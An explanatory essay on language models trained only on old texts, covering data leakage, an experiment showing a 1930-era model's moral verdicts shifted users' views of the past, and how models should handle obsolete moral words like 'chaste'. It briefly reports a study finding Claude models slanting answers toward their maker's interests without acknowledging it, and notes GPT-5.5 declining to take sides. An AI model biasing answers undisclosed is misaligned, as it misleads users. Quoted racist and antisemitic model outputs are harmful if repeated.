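Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next word or part of a word in enormous collections of text. A model trained only on books whose writers took honor and chastity seriously will therefore use "honor" and "chaste" much as those writers did. Its developers then have to decide how it should use such words with people who have given up those ideals.

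A vintage language model is one trained only on texts written before a chosen date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe talkie, the largest such model they knew of in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931, the cutoff for the American public domain. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, chose an earlier cutoff for TypewriterLM. They trained this 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913, nearly 98 percent of them from the Harvard Library's digitized books.

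Most people still professed to live by chastity at both training cutoffs, but British gentlemen had stopped dueling some sixty years before the earlier one, 1913. TypewriterLM has therefore learned "honor" both from men who fought duels and from later writers who found them absurd, so a 1913 cutoff does not give it the outlook of a person living in 1913.

### How later knowledge and values get in

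Levine and colleagues tried to keep everything written after 1930 out of talkie's training data, but did not fully succeed because some modern documents have wrong dates and some old books have later introductions or footnotes. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book with a new preface in its 1960 edition. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his laws. The current version can still give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations.

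Luo and colleagues traced a mention of the 1964 Civil Rights Act in TypewriterLM's answers to the way libraries catalog journals. Libraries may date a journal by the year it began, so later volumes of a journal founded before 1913 ended up in the training data. Dating is harder still when books carry no dates. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, set out to train a model on Chinese texts from before 1840 and at first dated each book by the first dynasty its opening lines seemed to mention. This method mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, for the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting collection mostly stopped at 1644 but had twentieth-century material scattered through it.

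Leaked facts are fairly easy to find by asking the model about them. Luo and colleagues asked their model about 1,168 events after 1913, and it correctly described and dated at most 0.1 percent of them. But it managed only about 6 percent of the earlier events, so it would have missed most of the later ones even if it had read about them. They warn that later social values may also have leaked in unnoticed, because detecting a value requires drawing out particular answers and judging them. This suggests that the word "chaste" is especially exposed to such leaks. A 1955 introduction to *Pamela* could treat the heroine's guarding of her virtue as amusing without containing any date or invention that a filter could catch.

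Chat training also brings in modern values. After its first training, a model only continues whatever text it receives, so developers train it further on example conversations. Levine and colleagues took questions and answers from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks. They then had Claude, a modern model, grade talkie's answers and hold conversations with it for further training. They admit that this "inevitably" makes talkie's behavior anachronistic, and after such training the earlier version answered in numbered lists, like a web article.

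Luo and colleagues used a stricter method for TypewriterLM. Each answer in its chat training could contain only words from one old passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the". This kept out modern vocabulary, but a modern model still ranked the examples for quality, so an answer about chastity can use only words from 1850 and still be the one a modern reader would have picked.

### What talkie's moral judgments did to people's beliefs

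Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, tested what happens when people talk to such a model about morality. They randomly assigned 240 adults in the United States and Britain to chat with either talkie or GPT-5.5, a modern model. Participants then guessed the verdict (good, bad or neither) and the reason their model would give when finishing sentences such as one about a man and a woman having relations before marriage.

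Each participant saw four of twelve such sentences. Besides premarital relations, the sentences covered married women's paid work, contraception, abortion, euthanasia, the death penalty, hitting children, interracial marriage, same-sex relations, gay teachers, women in high office and police permits for guns. The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve. For instance, Talkie answered that interracial marriage is unsuccessful because racial differences are hostile to harmony.

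The count of ten out of twelve exaggerates the difference between 1930 and now because the researchers deliberately chose contested subjects. GPT-5.5 also declined to take a side in 94 of 300 early attempts, so the researchers made it choose one, which turned some refusals into disagreements.

It is also unclear whether most people in 1930 agreed with talkie. Eight of the sentences came from Gallup polls, and talkie agreed with the majority in the oldest available poll on five of them. Coin tosses would match the majority on at least five of the eight more than a third of the time. Gallup began polling only in 1935, and some of the questions date from the 1960s, so a mismatch could also mean that opinion had changed since 1930. Yakura and colleagues describe the model as an extension of what people wrote and libraries preserved, not as a sample of what people believed.

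The experiment is even less informative about thick concepts. The researchers removed explicit moral words from the sentences and asked for a verdict of good or bad, which is a thin judgment. Chastity could appear only in the short reasons talkie gave. A model that condemned premarital relations as unchaste would have scored the same as one that condemned them as imprudent.

Still, the conversations changed what people believed about the past. Most people think that morals have declined, although surveys over many decades show people rating the morality of their own time about the same. Psychologists call this the illusion of moral decline. Before the conversation, participants in the talkie group rated people of a century ago 0.80 points higher than people today, on a seven-point scale, for how much they valued being kind, honest, nice and good. Afterward, they rated people of a century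 ago 0.07 points lower than people today. In the GPT-5.5 group, the gap shrank from 0.61 to 0.54. Ratings of people today hardly changed in either group, so talkie had mainly lowered people's opinion of the past.

The researchers measured this within minutes and don't know whether it lasted. Participants also knew that talkie was a historical model, and many questioned it about race, women's rights and homosexuality. They may have rated people in 1930 as less kind and honest because of its answers on those subjects. But the result suggests that readers will treat a vintage model's moral remarks as evidence about the people of its period, although talkie's answers match old polls little better than chance.

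### How well models speak for a period

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions drawn from 187 English texts dated 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s, and the answer comes from a text of that kind.

Two ways of scoring the models gave nearly opposite results. The version of talkie without chat training did best on a test of how much probability a model assigned to the real passage compared with false alternatives. When the models had to write their own answers, modern ones did much better. On the hardest questions, which asked for a passage that could have appeared in the given context, GPT-5.6 scored highest, at 71.7, and talkie's chat version scored 32.9, on a scale where authentic passages average 90.

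When GPT-6 Astra imitates the style of a given date, a program trained to date texts usually places its writing within four years of the target. But Underwood and colleagues found that modern models exaggerate whatever now seems strange about a period. Characters say "thee" and "thou" where they should not, and women become excessively pious. This suggests that such a model would also have Victorian mothers talk about chastity far too often, when even Hardy's *Tess of the d'Urbervilles* uses little of that vocabulary.

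Underwood and colleagues suggest an experiment that historians of chastity could use. They would take a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book and use a model to estimate how probable it is in books of other dates, countries and genres. If advice to girls about modesty became improbable in novels twenty years before it did in sermons, that would help date the loss. No model is yet accurate enough for this. Like word counts, the experiment would measure only published writing, which came disproportionately from an elite.

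The texts also contain the prejudices of their period. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained three small models on about three billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918, mostly in periodicals. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", one of them produced the stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The largest produced text in the style of a demographer, with made-up figures. It put 700,000 foreign Jews in a province, then gave the province's earlier Jewish population as 82,000 in all.

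That phrase makes such answers more likely, so Kocur also gave the largest model 2,577 openings that mentioned no group. About 12 percent of its continuations mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of these by hand and judged three prejudiced. That would put the share of prejudiced continuations at roughly 1 percent overall, but three cases are too few for a firm estimate. When five modern models judged a similar set, the share they rated prejudiced ranged from 6 to 40 percent.

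Kocur did not remove the prejudice, because a model without it would be less useful to historians. But he advises against letting the public talk to them without a filter and a visible explanation of what the models are.

### Three policies for "chaste"

A language model could use obsolete moral words as the old texts do, translate them into modern thin terms such as "wrong", or apply them correctly without endorsing them (disengaged use) and mark each use with a date and a community. The three policies compared here are inferences from the philosophy of thick concepts. None of these studies proposes a rule for such words, but they bear on how well each policy would work.

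Suppose a student asks whether Tess was chaste when she married. In Hardy's novel, Alec d'Urberville has sex with Tess while she is working for his mother, and Hardy leaves it unclear how far Alec forces her. She has a child, who dies. Later she marries Angel Clare, who confesses on their wedding night that he once spent two days with a woman in London. Tess forgives him and tells him about Alec, and he leaves her.

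A model trained on old texts uses a word like "chaste" as the texts do unless someone trains it otherwise. Asked about Hardy's Tess, it might answer that she was not chaste, since she had "fallen" before her marriage. This is useful to a historian who wants to know what the texts tend to say, but it hides their disagreements. Hardy's subtitle calls Tess "A Pure Woman", and Augustine had argued that violence cannot take away a woman's chastity. A model that gives its most probable answer will tend to give the most common opinion as if it were the only one.

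The same answer could do harm outside literature. A woman who has been raped might ask the model whether she is still chaste and get Angel's opinion of Tess. She would hear it as a judgment of her, and the model would not have said whose opinion it was or when it dates from.

**Translating into thin terms.** The model might say that Tess did nothing wrong, or that people at the time thought she had. Most readers will agree with the first answer, but it doesn't address the student's question. The second is misleading, because Angel admits that Tess was more sinned against than sinning and leaves her anyway. He tells her that the woman he loved was someone else in her shape. The word "wrong" can't explain this, since he is no longer judging what she did. It also can't explain why his own two days in London didn't count against him.

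Translation can change a meaning even when every word existed at the time. Underwood and colleagues compare an 1888 medical textbook, which calls the heart's stroke "the real cause" of blood flow, with a modern model's phrase "the primary driver". Only the old phrase implies a single cause. If the meaning of a medical description can change this way, the meaning of a moral word like "chastity" surely will too.

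The student may also not notice that the model has translated anything. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that several leading models let their own values bias their answers without acknowledging it. For example, Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user mentioned investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the user mentioned investing in OpenAI. That study did not test moral vocabulary, but some participants in the *Time Machine* experiment thought GPT-5.5's stress on autonomy, equality and preventing harm showed a liberal bias. A model with those priorities might well replace a question about chastity with a good but different question about consent.

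The model might give a date and community with its answer, saying that Tess was not chaste by the standard of most respectable English families around 1890, because she had had a child outside marriage. It could add that anyone who followed Augustine would say she was still chaste if Alec forced her, and that Hardy took her side. This explains why Angel leaves and why Hardy's readers might have argued about it, without pushing the student to think less of Tess.

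*Chronologic* offers some evidence that models can use such labels. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the wrong contexts for its questions, its score on the hardest ones fell from 68.0 to 54.3, so the label changes what the model writes. But a label is reliable only if the dates behind it are, and Liu's first collection shows how wrong those can be. An exact date also makes a caricature more convincing.

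Labels such as "according to Catholics" can be insulting when the community still exists. If a Catholic couple ask whether they may share a flat before their wedding if they do not have sex, a model that begins every sentence with that label treats their question as folklore. It could instead tell them what their church teaches, much as someone who never plays chess can tell a player which moves are legal. Queloz's warning about adding "for us" to a moral judgment also applies here, because the couple are asking what chastity requires, not what people like them believe it requires.

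A label also protects only the readers who see it. If the student copies only "Tess was not chaste" into her essay, her readers will see the sentence without the label, as they would under the first policy.

### How the verdict decides the policy

The right policy depends on whether chastity was refuted, eliminated, given a new reference, or abandoned because people lost confidence in it. The table gives the answer about Tess that seems best in each case. These answers are again inferences from the philosophy.

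| If the concept was | A good answer about Tess | Closest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | Her neighbors called her unchaste, but the word assumed something false about women | Marked use, with a correction |
| Eliminated | She had had a child by Alec, who may have forced her | Translation, but into plain description |
| Given a new reference | Not in the sense of 1890; today people may use the word only for those who abstain from sex | Marked use, with the date essential |
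| Abandoned through loss of confidence | Probably not, by the standard Angel applied, but that is no reason to think less of her | Marked use |

If the concept of chastity was refuted, it isn't enough for the model to say when people used the word. An encyclopedia that defined phlogiston as the eighteenth-century name for the substance that leaves a burning log would mislead readers unless it added that no such substance exists. Some beliefs connected with chastity are false whether or not the concept itself was refuted, and the model should say so. If a student asks how a Victorian doctor could tell whether a girl was a virgin, the model should explain that he could not, even if every text it was trained on says he could.

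If a moral concept was eliminated, the model can usually do without the word for it. A student reading *Tess of the d'Urbervilles* learns more from the facts about Alec than from a judgment that sums them up. Thin terms such as "bad" or "wrong" are a poor substitute for the old word because they replace one judgment with another. But the model may still need the word "chaste" to tell a historian which heroines Hardy's contemporaries would have described that way.

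A change of reference makes the first policy most dangerous, because neither side may notice the misunderstanding. When Kocur asked his largest model when Poland joined the European Union, it answered 1669 and treated the union as one between dynasties. A vintage model could make the same mistake with "honor". A student accused of cheating by a classmate might ask whether he must defend his honor, by which he means clearing his name with the honor committee. The model might reply that no gentleman could let such a charge pass, and the student might take this as encouragement to file an appeal.

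The third policy fits loss of confidence best, because it lets the model apply a concept without endorsing it, as a disengaged user does. The model can tell the student that Tess was unchaste by Angel's standard without presenting this as a reason to despise her. Translation would wrongly suggest that Angel was mistaken about the facts.

Developers can't wait for philosophers to agree on the verdict, which may differ for Hume's concept and Aquinas's, so the third policy does the least damage. If the concept turns out to have been refuted, the model has left out a correction that it can add later, whereas under the first policy it would have endorsed a falsehood. If believers turn out to be right about chastity, the model has at least described their view accurately instead of hiding a truth, as it would have under the second policy.

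Historians are the exception, because someone studying how often old texts condemn women like Tess needs a model that repeats the condemnation. Kocur's models are useful to historians of antisemitism for the same reason: they reproduce antisemitism. His advice also suits moral words, so researchers can have the unfiltered model and its documentation, while the public should get one that explains whose judgment it is repeating.
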